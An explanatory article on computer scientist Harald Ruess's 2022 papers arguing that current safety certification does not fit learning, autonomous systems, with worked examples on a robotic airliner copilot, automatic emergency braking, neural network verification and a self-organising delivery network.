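# Harald Ruess on trustworthy embodied and autonomous systems

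## Who Harald Ruess is, and why he says a robotic copilot does not fit current certification

Harald Ruess (Rueß in German) is a computer scientist who specialises in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software meets its requirements. In 2022 he published two position papers on machines that learn and act with little human supervision, including aircraft copilots, cars, delivery networks and personal software assistants. He argued that the procedures companies and authorities use to establish that software is safe do not fit such machines, and he listed what engineers would have to develop instead. The papers are conceptual; he reasons from scenarios and describes many of his claims as hypotheses that still need support.

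### Career and papers

Ruess came to the subject from logic. The staff page *Dr. Harald Ruess* lists him as a principal computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. There he helped develop satisfiability modulo theories, a family of algorithms that decide whether any values can make a logical formula about numbers, lists and similar objects true. Engineers use them to look for faults in chips and programs. According to fortiss' *Dr. Harald Rueß receives internationally-renowned CAV award*, the work earned him a leading prize in computer-aided verification.

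By then he was Scientific Managing Director of fortiss, Bavaria's research institute for software-intensive systems. fortiss is a non-profit limited company in Munich. The state holds a majority of its shares, and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German applied-research organisation, holds the rest. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Fortiss*, the institute's task is to work with universities and technology companies on methods for building software and on reliable cyber-physical systems, which are machines whose computers sense and control physical processes.

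Rueß no longer holds the post. Holger Pfeifer has been managing director since 2023, according to fortiss' *Managing director*. The November 2025 version of fortiss' *Institute management and research fellows* lists Alexander Pretschner as scientific director and Pfeifer as scientific managing director, and does not include Rueß. He probably left during 2023. In January of that year he gave fortiss as his address on Ruess and Shankar's *Evidential Transactions with Cyberlogic* (2023), and in December he gave Entalus Computer Science Labs on the preprint of his *A Decision Method for Elementary Stream Calculus* (2024).

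The broader of the two position papers has two versions. Rueß's *fortiss View on Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2022) is dated 10 January, and version 2.0, *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022), is dated 15 March. The other paper, *Safe AI* (2022), is dated 4 February and deals only with safety. Rueß wrote it with Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. The German economics ministry funded the broader paper through a project called "Embodied Intelligence – The Next Big Thing", and the Bavarian economics ministry supported both papers.

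In the acknowledgements, Rueß credits John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar, two SRI colleagues who work on the rigorous design of increasingly autonomous machines, with strongly influencing the paper. The copilot scenario is largely Rushby's. Manfred Broy, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich, commented on drafts and co-edited an earlier research agenda on cyber-physical systems that Rueß draws on heavily. Rueß adds that probably none of the people he thanks would agree with every hypothesis in the paper.

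### How developers show that software is safe

Verification is checking, by test, proof or monitoring, that a system or component meets a stated requirement. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certify an aircraft type as a whole, and the manufacturer has to show, among other things, that the onboard software is fit for its task. Manufacturers usually do this by following DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011 and that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C.

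Under DO-178C, developers first grade each piece of software by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). They then write requirements for what the software must do, break these into more detailed ones, and write code to satisfy them. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must trace forward to a test. Level A software must meet 71 objectives. One is that tests must show that each condition in a decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own.

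Car makers use ISO 26262, which adapts the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could create and rate each one by how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could still avert the harm. These ratings, including the one for the driver's ability to step in, combine into an integrity level from A to D, and level D requires the strictest development methods.

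Developers can also present their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links the evidence to a claim about the system. A safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. Rueß and Burton favour assurance cases because they concern the actual product, whereas older standards, in their account, mostly establish that the developers followed an approved process.

They find four assumptions underneath current practice:

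- The system is deterministic. The same input in the same state always gives the same output, so a test that passes today predicts what the system will do tomorrow.
- Engineers know the operating context, meaning the surroundings and conditions in which the system has to work, well enough to plan for what can happen there.
- A responsible human can take over when the system meets something it cannot handle.
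- The specification is complete and correct before the system enters service, which leaves no room for learning after release.

These describe how engineers work with the standards more than what the standards contain. DO-178C, for example, covers the step from requirements to code. The requirements come from the engineers who design the aircraft, and a mistake in them carries through to the code. In *Artificial intelligence*, a fortiss interview from around the turn of 2021, Rueß credited standards with the fact that no commercial aircraft had crashed solely because of a software malfunction. The word "solely" matters because in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down on false readings from a single sensor. The code met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. The record Rueß cites is real, but it is a record of building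 software to specification, and that specification is harder to write for a learning machine.

### The robotic copilot

Rueß imagines a robot in the second seat of an airliner. On a long flight with two pilots, one could sleep while the other flew with the robot's help. A further step would be a cockpit with a single pilot. He insists the robot would have to be more like a human copilot than an autopilot.

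An autopilot holds a height, heading or speed, follows a programmed route, and can land the aircraft at suitably equipped airports. Its designers decided all of this in advance, and it does not learn in flight. When its inputs stop making sense, it disconnects and leaves the pilots to fly the aircraft. Rueß calls such machines functionally automated, and all four assumptions hold for them.

Some of the copilot's duties, such as lowering the landing gear or setting the flaps, are ordinary automation and pose no problem. Radio work is harder because a controller may phrase an instruction in a way that nobody anticipated, over a bad connection. The part of the robot that understands speech would almost certainly be a learning-enabled component, one whose behaviour comes from training on data. Such a component can be deterministic in the narrow sense and still give a surprising answer to a sentence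 slightly unlike those it trained on, so a passed test tells an inspector little about similar cases. Interpreting weather and changing the route also strain the assumption of a known operating context, because the robot has to judge situations that its designers could describe only in outline.

The robot also has to monitor the pilot. If something fails, it should diagnose the fault, explain it, and work out a remedy with the pilot, using a model of what the pilot currently believes. In conventional safety engineering the human is the backup, but here the human is also a possible source of failure, and the robot has to decide when the human has failed.

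The robot might take over entirely if there is smoke in the cockpit. Rueß also has it handle contradictory sensor readings without an orderly handover to a person, and he suggests that it might hold pitch and thrust better than a human under stress. He refers to Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked that aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected as designed, and the crew pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. Keeping a known pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft flying. The accident supports Rueß's point that a human fallback can itself fail. It is weaker evidence that a learning machine would have coped, because conventional software could follow a rule as simple as holding a fixed pitch and thrust.

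The hardest case is severe damage to the airframe. The aircraft no longer responds to its controls as it did, and Rueß expects the robot to relearn how to fly it in real time. None of the certification assumptions holds here. The robot learns the new behaviour in service, so it did not exist when the authority examined the system. Nobody specified the damaged aircraft as an operating context, and a pilot who has never flown it in that state may not be a reliable fallback.

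In presenting the scenario, Rueß does not discuss whether an authority could examine the learning procedure and its limits instead of each behaviour it might produce. The procedure is itself a program, so engineers can freeze it before release, make it deterministic, and limit how far it may alter the controls. NASA took a step in this direction in the 2000s, when it flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adapted the flight controls to simulated failures, and a test pilot on board who could switch it off. Engineers would still have to prove that the procedure settles on something flyable, quickly enough, for damage that no one listed beforehand. That problem is narrower and more tractable than the general objection that nobody can certify a system that learns.

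### From embedded to embodied systems

The copilot is an example of what Rueß calls an embodied system. He defines this as a decentralised, self-learning and self-organising group of actors that work together on complex tasks in real surroundings that nobody can fully predict. An actor may be a robot or a program, so a body is optional. Rueß remarks that if the copilot only has to support a pilot's decisions, software in the cockpit is enough and the robot is unnecessary.

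He says embodied systems have five characteristics. They are *cognitive*, meaning they build a model of their situation and plan from it. They are *intent-driven*, meaning people tell them what outcome they want and leave the means to the machine. These intents can change while the system runs. The systems are also *federated*, meaning independent actors negotiate and coordinate to do something none could do alone. They are *autonomous*, acting increasingly on their own knowledge, beliefs and preferences. They are *self-learning*, improving through experience and deliberate exploration.

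A single copilot fits four of these well. It is federated only in a limited sense, in that it interacts with the pilot, the cabin crew and air traffic control.

Rueß contrasts this class with embedded systems, such as autopilots, which are computers built into a device for a fixed task in a well-defined setting.

| | Embedded systems | Embodied systems |
|---|---|---|
| How the parts are organised | Around one centre | As a federation of separate actors |
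| How they behave | The same way every time | In ways that are mostly hard to predict |
| Where they work | In a setting that engineers defined beforehand | In a setting that is partly unknown |
| How they change after release | Engineers install updates | They learn for themselves |
| What people ask of them | That they work dependably | That they deserve trust, which includes lawful and ethical conduct |
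| Whether a human is in control | Yes | Less and less |

The table describes two ends of a range, and most of what engineers build today lies somewhere between. A driver-assistance camera with a neural network that the manufacturer trained once and then froze operates in an uncertain context, but it does not learn on the road and the driver stays in charge. Engineers therefore have to check each row to decide whether a machine belongs in the right-hand column, and the rows have quite different consequences for certification. The loss of human control, in the last row, raises questions that go well beyond aircraft.

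### Can nobody certify such a system?

Rueß states flatly that embodied systems "cannot be certified", because current regimes require developers to fully specify and verify a system's behaviour and operating context before it enters service. His conclusion follows, but partly by definition, since he defines embodied systems as machines that keep learning in surroundings nobody can fully describe. His argument does not yet cover a machine that learns only during development.

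He overstates the other half, about what the regimes require. Authorities can write special conditions for a design that existing rules do not foresee, and DO-178C lets developers propose alternative methods. The requirement for a human fallback is not absolute either. In 2020 the FAA certified a small aircraft with Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that chooses an airport, broadcasts the landing plan by radio and lands the aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. Autoland uses conventional software and does not learn in flight, so only one of the four assumptions, the human fallback, no longer holds for this certified product.

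Rueß and Burton write that DO-178C and ISO 26262 "cannot readily be applied" to AI systems. They concede that engineers can sometimes work around this, for instance by restricting what the AI may do or by pairing it with a conventional backup controller, but in their view this works only for a small class of machines. They also point to a proposed alternative to DO-178C, the Overarching Properties, under which a developer argues directly that the system does what it should under foreseeable conditions, that its specification correctly describes what it should do, and that it causes no unacceptable harm. The second property addresses the kind of mistake behind the 737 MAX crashes. In 2022 they saw no sign that certifiers had adopted the scheme widely.

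Some of what was missing already existed at his own institute, fortiss, which led the development of VDE-AR-E 2842-61. This is a German guideline, written in English, for the design and trustworthiness of what it calls autonomous/cognitive systems. It is based on an October 2020 white paper, *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, by two fortiss researchers, Putzer and Wozniak. They took the life cycle of the existing safety standards and made two changes. First, before anyone designs the machine, a team describes the whole setting, including the users and how they share the work with the machine, because most hazards arise from putting a system into an environment. Second, AI becomes a third technology beside hardware and software, with its own development steps.

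AI needs a separate track because each unit of code in ordinary software can be traced to a written requirement, whereas a neural network has no such units and its requirements are implicit in the training data. Putzer and Wozniak therefore propose an "AI blueprint", a template process for developing one kind of AI. For a neural network that learns from labelled examples, the developers start from requirements that include a level of trustworthiness to reach. They then prepare the data, design the network and train it, checking each step and keeping separate data for training and testing. They deliver the network with an "uncertainty confidence indicator" that expresses how much trust their methods justify. The finished system comes with an assurance case, and the manufacturer continues to monitor it after release.

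This goes a long way toward answering the complaint that no process exists, but it answers the complaint about certification less well. Putzer and Wozniak left the detailed discussion of the confidence indicator to later papers, so the white paper doesn't explain how to calculate the number on which trust is supposed to rest. In the fortiss interview, Henrik Putzer said that someone still had to work out how a technical inspection body could examine an AI system, in some industries within weeks, and that this would take different know-how and methods. Rueß was more upbeat in the same interview. Asked whether the guideline met what an ethics commission had called for, he said it already did. In March 2022, however, he wrote that generally accepted processes for building predictable machine learning were largely missing, and he mentioned the VDE guideline in a footnote as an emerging standard.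 His later judgement seems better, because a certificate needs an authority that accepts the result, and a guideline only tells developers what to do.

The older standards are also more applicable than "cannot readily be applied" suggests. Putzer and Wozniak cite a 2018 analysis by Rick Salay and colleagues of the 34 methods that ISO 26262 lists for developing software units. Salay and colleagues found that most of the methods could also be used for machine learning, and that seven needed adaptation. Putzer and Wozniak object that such work covers only individual components and leaves out how the machine interacts with a changing environment. Rueß also locates the problem in that interaction.

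Aviation regulators have since taken a middle course. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, not models that keep learning in operation. In November 2025 the agency put its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI out for comment. SAE, an American standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write a development standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. It also concentrates on models that no longer change once installed. This approach could plausibly work for a speech recogniser for the copilot's radio or a network that interprets weather radar, but not for a robot that relearns to fly in mid-air.

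EASA has been cautious about the cockpit itself. It commissioned a study of flights with a single pilot throughout and of flights in which one pilot rests during cruise while the other flies alone. The resting-pilot arrangement is close to the first use Rueß gives his copilot. The researchers reported in 2025 that they could not sufficiently demonstrate that this arrangement would be as safe as today's two-person crews. Their concerns were mostly about the pilots: fatigue, grogginess after waking, sudden incapacity, and the loss of a colleague who checks one's actions. They assessed cockpits much like today's, without the kind of robotic copilot Rueß describes. Such a machine might ease the last two concerns, but its maker would first have to show that it reliably detects an incapacitated pilot and does not take control from a healthy one.

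## Automatic emergency braking: what a safe car requires of its neural network

Automatic emergency braking monitors the road ahead and brakes when a collision is imminent, overriding the driver if necessary. Rueß and Burton use it as the running example in *Safe AI*. It is much simpler than a robotic copilot, so engineers can define what "safe" means and work backwards to what the neural network has to get right. One assumption behind current practice is that a human can serve as a fallback, but emergency braking acts in moments when a human would react too slowly. It can also cause an accident if it brakes for no reason in front of another car.

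### From a safe car to a requirement on the network

The system runs in a sense-plan-act loop. Sensors record the road. A perception component, usually a neural network, turns the recordings into a context model, which holds the positions, outlines and movements of nearby cars and cyclists. A controller uses this model to decide whether to brake. The brakes act, the situation changes, and the loop starts again.

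Rueß and Burton call the set of situations known to be safe the safety envelope, S. They require that EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that if the car is in a safe situation when the braking system, EB, acts, it ends up in a safe situation. A car that starts in S therefore stays in S on every pass through the loop.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, that a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. The system needs 0.2 seconds to respond, during which the car covers 4 m. It then brakes at 8 m/s² and needs another 25 m to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). At this speed, S therefore contains every situation in which the stationary vehicle is at least 29 m away.

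Suppose the controller brakes when the network's estimate of the distance falls to 32 m. If the network overestimates by 3 m, the true distance at that moment is 29 m and the car just stops in time. The network must therefore never overestimate the distance by more than 3 m. This assumes continuous sensing. With ten images a second, the car could travel 2 m between images, which would leave only 1 m for the network's error. Underestimates also need a limit, because they make the car brake too early.

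This backward reasoning yields what computer scientists call a weakest precondition, the least that must hold before a program runs to guarantee the desired result afterwards. In the paper's notation, wp(controller)(S) is what must hold before the controller acts so that the car stays in S. Rueß and Burton make this the requirement on the perception component. Separate teams can then develop the network and the controller, as long as both respect this condition.

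The condition holds only for the road it was worked out for. On a wet road the same car might brake at 5 m/s² and need 44 m to stop. A controller that waits until 32 m would brake 12 m too late, and even with a perfect distance estimate the car would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s (40 km/h). A correct proof that the network's error stays below 3 m would therefore not be enough to show that the car is safe on that road.

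Rueß and Burton acknowledge that envelopes depend heavily on context and that engineers know little about how to construct them systematically. They suggest that a system could learn its envelope and adjust it while driving. The car would then need a reliable estimate of the road's grip, and someone would have to verify that estimate too.

### Errors in the formulas

The reasoning is sound, but the formulas in *Safe AI* do not quite express it. The paper requires that for every situation x in S, perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S), where ∈ means "belongs to". Taken literally, this makes the same set of outputs acceptable whatever the true situation is.

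A fixed set of permitted outputs cannot work. If the network estimates 35 m, the controller does not brake, which is fine if the obstacle is really 40 m away but dangerous if it is 29 m away. A fixed set cannot permit 35 m in the first case and forbid it in the second. Only estimates of 32 m or less are safe whatever the true distance, and a network that produced only those would keep the car braking permanently. The set of permitted outputs therefore has to depend on x. In this example, the estimate may exceed the true distance by at most 3 m. The paper's formula works if the context model also contains the true situation, but Rueß and Burton describe the context model as built by perception from sensor data.

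A more consequential error concerns updates. Rueß and Burton want to replace a controller without verifying the network again, and they require wp(controller′)(S) ⊆ wp(controller)(S), where controller′ is the new version. This condition appears to be backwards. Suppose the new controller waits until the estimated distance falls to 30 m. It tolerates an overestimate of only 1 m, so it is safe in fewer cases than the old one and satisfies the condition. But a network that can overestimate by 2.5 m, which was good enough for the old controller, could now make the car start braking at a true distance of 27.5 m, which is 1.5 m too late. The new controller has to be safe wherever the old one was, so the condition should be wp(controller)(S) ⊆ wp(controller′)(S). A controller with a threshold of 34 m would satisfy the corrected condition, although it would make the car brake earlier.

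The paper's general safety condition, wp(perception)(wp(controller)(S)) ⊆ S, is reversed in the same way. It means that every situation from which the loop ends safely lies in S, whereas safety requires the loop to end safely from every situation in S. The paper's next line has the containment the right way round, so this is probably a slip of notation. But an engineer who copied the update condition into a release procedure would approve the wrong controllers.

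### Proving something about a neural network

It is hard to prove that a network never overestimates a distance by more than 3 m, because nobody can define mathematically which camera images show a car at 29 m. Researchers have mostly proved an easier property, that small changes to the input do not change the output. Rueß and Burton call a network locally ε-resilient at an input x if it gives the same or a similar output for every input that differs from x by less than ε. If this holds at every input, the network is globally ε-resilient.

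A resilient network can still be wrong. It could report that a truck 25 m away is 40 m away, and keep doing so under every small disturbance. Global resilience is also too strict for a network that classifies inputs, if its output must stay exactly the same. Such a network must have a boundary between the images it labels "car" and those it labels "road", and a tiny change to an image right beside that boundary can change its label.

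Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) avoided this difficulty in an earlier fortiss paper, *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, by considering only inputs for which the network rates one class at least α times as probable as any other. They then looked for the smallest total change to any such input that makes the network lose its confidence, which in their experiments meant that at least two other classes became as probable as the original one. No smaller change has this effect on any confident input, including untested ones.

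To find this smallest change, Cheng and colleagues translated the network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole-number values. Most of the neurons they used output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, so a 0-or-1 variable can record which case applies. In principle, the solver has to consider every combination of these variables, and the number of combinations doubles with each such neuron. They reduced the work by first calculating the range of values each neuron could take, and by splitting the search across many processors.

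They began with an easier task, checking whether a single input tolerates a change of a given size. On a network with 200 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits, the plainest translation exceeded the one-hour limit in seven of ten checks. With the improvements, only two remained undecided. They calculated the maximum resilience over all confident inputs only for much smaller networks. One with 15 hidden neurons took less than two seconds. Networks with 70 hidden neurons, which chose manoeuvres in a highway driving game, took between one and a half and 37 minutes, though some were that fast only because a high α excluded most inputs. The researchers called their work "only a first tiny step".

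Verifiers now attempt much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark networks ranging from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. The digit network of 2017 had roughly 37,000, if its layers were fully connected. The largest benchmark network, an image classifier called VGG-16, was also used in the previous year's contest, which is described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A verifier can run out of time on a network of any of these sizes, and one entrant in both years used a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

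One of the 2026 benchmarks is similar to the braking example. A generator network draws a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays near the chosen distance. These networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, but the only inputs that vary are the distance and four numbers that alter the scene. This makes the search far smaller than one over all possible pixel values. However, the result applies only to pictures that the generator can draw, and a real vehicle in low sun may not resemble any of them.

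In 2022 Rueß wrote that such methods typically do not scale to real networks with millions of neurons. That is too pessimistic about current tools, at least for narrow properties. His warning about rounding has held up better. Verification assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a proof about the model can miss a defect in the running program. For the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the rules for checking counterexamples because of rounding, and they acknowledge that borderline cases can still give different results depending on how the software executes the network.

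### What testing can add

Engineers could instead measure how often the whole car fails. Rueß and Burton give one hazardous event in 10⁹ as an example of a tolerable level. They don't state the unit, but it is usually hours.

If hazards occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 10⁹ hours, engineers need a test so long that a car with that rate would pass it only 5% of the time. This requires λT ≈ 3, or about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a hazard. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would need more than eight years to log those hours. The software could not change during that time, and the test driving would have to be representative of future driving.

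Simulation is faster, but someone has to show that the simulated hours count as evidence of safety. Joseph Sifakis, who shared the Turing Award for work on automated verification, and David Harel consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate an entire autonomous system (*Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, 2023). But because some simulated miles test a system much more than others, they deny that a low accident rate per mile nearly guarantees safety. They propose grouping situations that should lead to the same behaviour and testing a sample from each group.

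Rueß and Burton describe a similar approach, in which engineers divide the possible scenes by attributes such as snow or rain. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give about a million combinations, so engineers settle for covering, say, every pair of attributes, which takes only 760 combinations of values. But testing is much better at finding defects than at providing evidence that none remain. In the paper's example of a rare event, a white truck, the bright sky behind it, the truck's height and its angle to the car all contributed to a fatal crash of a car under automated control. A test set that covers every pair could miss that combination of four.

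### Carrying uncertainty forward to the whole car

Rueß and Burton therefore propose measuring the remaining uncertainty and reducing it to a tolerable level. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from random variation such as sensor noise, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example, a network trained on few pictures of cyclists in snow can be trained on more.

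One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks from different starting points and see how much their answers differ. Another is to measure how far a new image lies from the training images. Rueß and Burton point out that the distance measure gives zero uncertainty for a training image even if the network gets that image wrong. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

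Engineers then have to work out how these uncertainties affect braking. In the example, an error of up to 3 m in the network's estimate shifts the necessary braking point by up to 3 m. Not knowing whether the road allows braking at 5 or 8 m/s² shifts it by 15 m. A better estimate of grip would therefore help this car much more than a better network. This supports Rueß's claim that engineers should care less about the uncertainty of single components than about that of the whole system.

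*Safe AI* also offers a calculation with probabilities. It separates a fault, where the perception component breaks its requirement, from a failure, where the whole car acts unsafely. Many faults are harmless, because an error of 5 m rarely matters when the obstacle is 100 m away. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(Failure | Faulty) × P(Faulty) = P(Faulty | Failure) × P(Failure)

Suppose the network breaks its requirement in one of 10,000 emergencies, and one in 50 of these faults leads to a collision. The left side is then two in a million. Rueß and Burton assume that every other part of the car is perfect, so every failure involves a faulty network and P(Faulty | Failure) is 1. The probability of a collision is then also two in a million. But if wet roads and worn brakes cause half of all collisions, P(Faulty | Failure) is one half and the probability of a collision is four in a million.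 When the assumption is false, as in the earlier wet-road example, it makes the car look safer than it is. Rueß and Burton present the calculation as a sketch of a style of reasoning, and say that engineers still lack a comprehensive set of methods for it.

### A safe backup channel

If nobody can show that the network is good enough, engineers can design the car to depend on it less. In a Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally controls the car, with a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe as a backup. A decision module monitors the car and switches to the backup when the car is at risk of violating the safety rules. Engineers can develop the backup and the decision module by conventional methods, so the safety argument no longer has to rely on the neural network.

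Rueß and Burton accept such a backup only for a small class of machines, because it does not support autonomy and self-learning. Their objection is convincing for the copilot, since a damaged aircraft may have no simple controller that can fly it, but much less so for emergency braking, because a car can usually stop and radar can measure distance without a neural network. So their running example, emergency braking, falls in the small class where they accept a backup.

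The backup still needs information that does not come from the network. If both channels depend on the same camera, glare can disable them together. The switch also has to act in time, at 29 m on the dry road and 44 m on the wet one, so it needs the grip estimate as much as the original controller did.

Sifakis and Harel give such monitors a larger role. They recommend a hybrid design, in which neural networks interpret the sensor data and conventional, model-based software makes most of the decisions. Engineers then prove that the conventional parts are correct, assuming that the learned parts are, which Sifakis and Harel call relative verification. At runtime, a trusted monitor switches control to a trusted system when something goes wrong, and back when the original system has recovered.

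Relative verification of the braking example would show that the car stops in time if the distance error is at most 3 m and the road allows braking at 8 m/s². Rueß and Burton derive the same requirement by weakest precondition, so the two proposals are more alike than their terminology suggests, but they differ over the assumption about the network. Sifakis and Harel hold that engineers cannot formally verify learned parts, while Rueß and Burton want to verify what they can and quantify the rest. Progress in verification supports Rueß and Burton on narrow properties. Sifakis and Harel have the stronger case on whole traffic systems, since safe parts can still combine badly. For example, four cars that each obey the right-of-way rule can wait for one another forever at a four-way stop.

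### Would a network trained in Phoenix fail elsewhere?

Rueß predicted that an end-to-end controller, a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, would "fail miserably" in Algiers or around the Gateway of India in Mumbai if it had been trained on the outskirts of Phoenix. He thought it would have learned to imitate local scenes rather than to drive. Later events have made this prediction partly outdated.

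Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, first offered driverless rides to the public around Phoenix. By the end of 2025 it also carried passengers without a driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This expansion shows that a company can extend learned driving to new cities, but it does not test the prediction, because Waymo collects data in each city before it opens there, its cars use detailed maps, lidar and radar as well as cameras, and all five areas share American road rules.

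The British company Wayve comes closer, since it uses an end-to-end learned model and does not need detailed maps. It first tested its cars on roads in Britain and has since tested them in the United States, Germany and Japan. The tests abroad used safety drivers and additional local training data, neither of which Rueß's controller gets. His prediction about an unchanged network in a radically different city therefore remains untested, but the broader idea that a learned driver works only where it was first trained looks wrong.

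A self-driving car can also face an unfamiliar situation on familiar streets. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the number of requests caused delays. The power cut had changed the operating context, and a procedure that worked for one dark junction did not work for hundreds.

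### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of car makers

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Burton led its development. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the sensors or algorithms are inadequate for the situation. A PAS is a step short of a full international standard.

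Under ISO/PAS 8800, car makers derive safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle, much as the 3 m limit follows from the stopping distance. They must also specify and check the training and test data, analyse how errors in the component could lead to hazards, monitor the component after release, and bring the evidence together in an assurance argument.

This fills much of the procedural gap that Rueß and Burton described in 2022. The manufacturer still chooses the methods and justifies how much error is acceptable, so the numbers and proofs are still missing. For the braking system, engineers would have to defend both the 3 m limit and the claim that the car will recognise roads where that limit no longer holds.

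## A self-organising delivery network: assurance that continues during operation

In Rueß's retail network, a customer orders something that does not exist yet, and independent factories, warehouses and carriers form a temporary group to make and deliver it. No single company designs the whole network and answers for its safety, as a car maker does for a braking system.

The customer assembles a design, perhaps for machine-knitted shoes or a drone with a special task, from existing patterns. Software turns the design into a production plan, and factories and carriers bid for parts of it. Bids are chosen according to the customer's priorities. One customer might accept a two-day delay for a lower price, while another might insist on climate-neutral transport or goods made without child labour. Rueß thinks such networks could make platforms like Amazon unnecessary, and that engineers could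 largely build a prototype with the technology of 2022. But he thinks they still lacked a basic understanding of how to combine designs and services from many parties, and a way to do so on a large scale.

### How contracts form the group

The members find each other through what Rueß calls self-integration. They link up by smart contracts, written as software that the parties' computers can run. A ship might offer to carry goods of type A from any port in a set B to any port in a set C, for a payment of type D. A customer whose goods, ports and payment match the offer can accept. If the customer's destination is not in C, the ship may add it to the route for a small fee.

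Some conditions apply to all the contracts together. Suppose production takes 4 days, the voyage 10 and the final delivery 2, and the customer has been promised the order within 18 days. If each contract allows one day's delay, all three members can keep their contracts and the order can still arrive on day 19.

If the ship gets stuck in a canal, the members cancel or renegotiate the affected contracts and look for another combination that meets the order, such as one with a train or an aircraft in place of the ship. Rueß compares this to how fault-tolerant computers detect a fault, isolate it and recover. Recovery is harder with physical goods than in software. A program can withdraw its choice of ship, but if the goods are already on board, the factory may have to make them again.

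Rueß also wants a higher authority to collect evidence of broken contracts and penalise the culprits. He leaves open whether anyone should deploy such a network in society without a coordinating authority.

### Why safe members can make an unsafe whole

Suppose the order is a drone with spare lithium-ion batteries (this example is not Rueß's). The factory packs the batteries fully charged, which is acceptable for the sea voyage. When the ship gets stuck, the network books a cargo aircraft. Air-freight rules normally limit lithium-ion batteries packed on their own to 30% charge, because fuller batteries are a greater fire hazard. But the booking program gives the airline only the cargo's weight, size and destination. The aircraft therefore takes off with a fire hazard on board, even though the factory followed the rules for ships and the airline followed the rules for the cargo described to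 it.

Rueß distinguishes composition, which preserves the properties the members already have, from compositionality, which requires engineers to analyse the properties that emerge when the members combine, including safety. Rueß and Burton add that when systems from different makers form a group ad hoc, no single manufacturer controls the group, so it is unclear how far anyone's safety analysis should reach. In hindsight, it is obvious that the contract must pass on the batteries' handling conditions along with the cargo, but it is much harder to think of every such condition before the network makes an unplanned combination.

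### Tests, standards and proofs before operation

Rueß argues that test results go out of date as soon as the network evolves, so engineers have to test again. He considers process standards difficult or impossible to apply to many such systems, because members keep joining new groups. Working under these standards is also slow, and he cites reports that changing one line of safety-critical aerospace code has in some cases cost a seven-figure dollar sum.

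A single proof could in principle cover every future version of the network. Rueß thought this unrealistic because formal verification was "still largely manual", and in 2022 he had good grounds. The best-known example of such verification is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), verifying its roughly 10,000 lines of code took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof.

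For much ordinary software, AI has since overturned this premise. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of the programming language F*, reports that AI agents built a verified version of TLS 1.3, a protocol that secures internet connections, and that it works with existing software. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow that proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs with almost no human labour and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

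Proofs can now keep up with changing code as well. Engineers keep rewriting Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt to optimise it for new chips, and according to slides by Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, the proofs adapt to these changes. The slides quote Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

This is not yet normal practice. In May, Yao (2026) wrote in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code was still rare in production because it was expensive. A delivery network consists almost entirely of concurrent processes, which run at the same time and share data. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that benchmarks for earlier AI provers left out concurrency.

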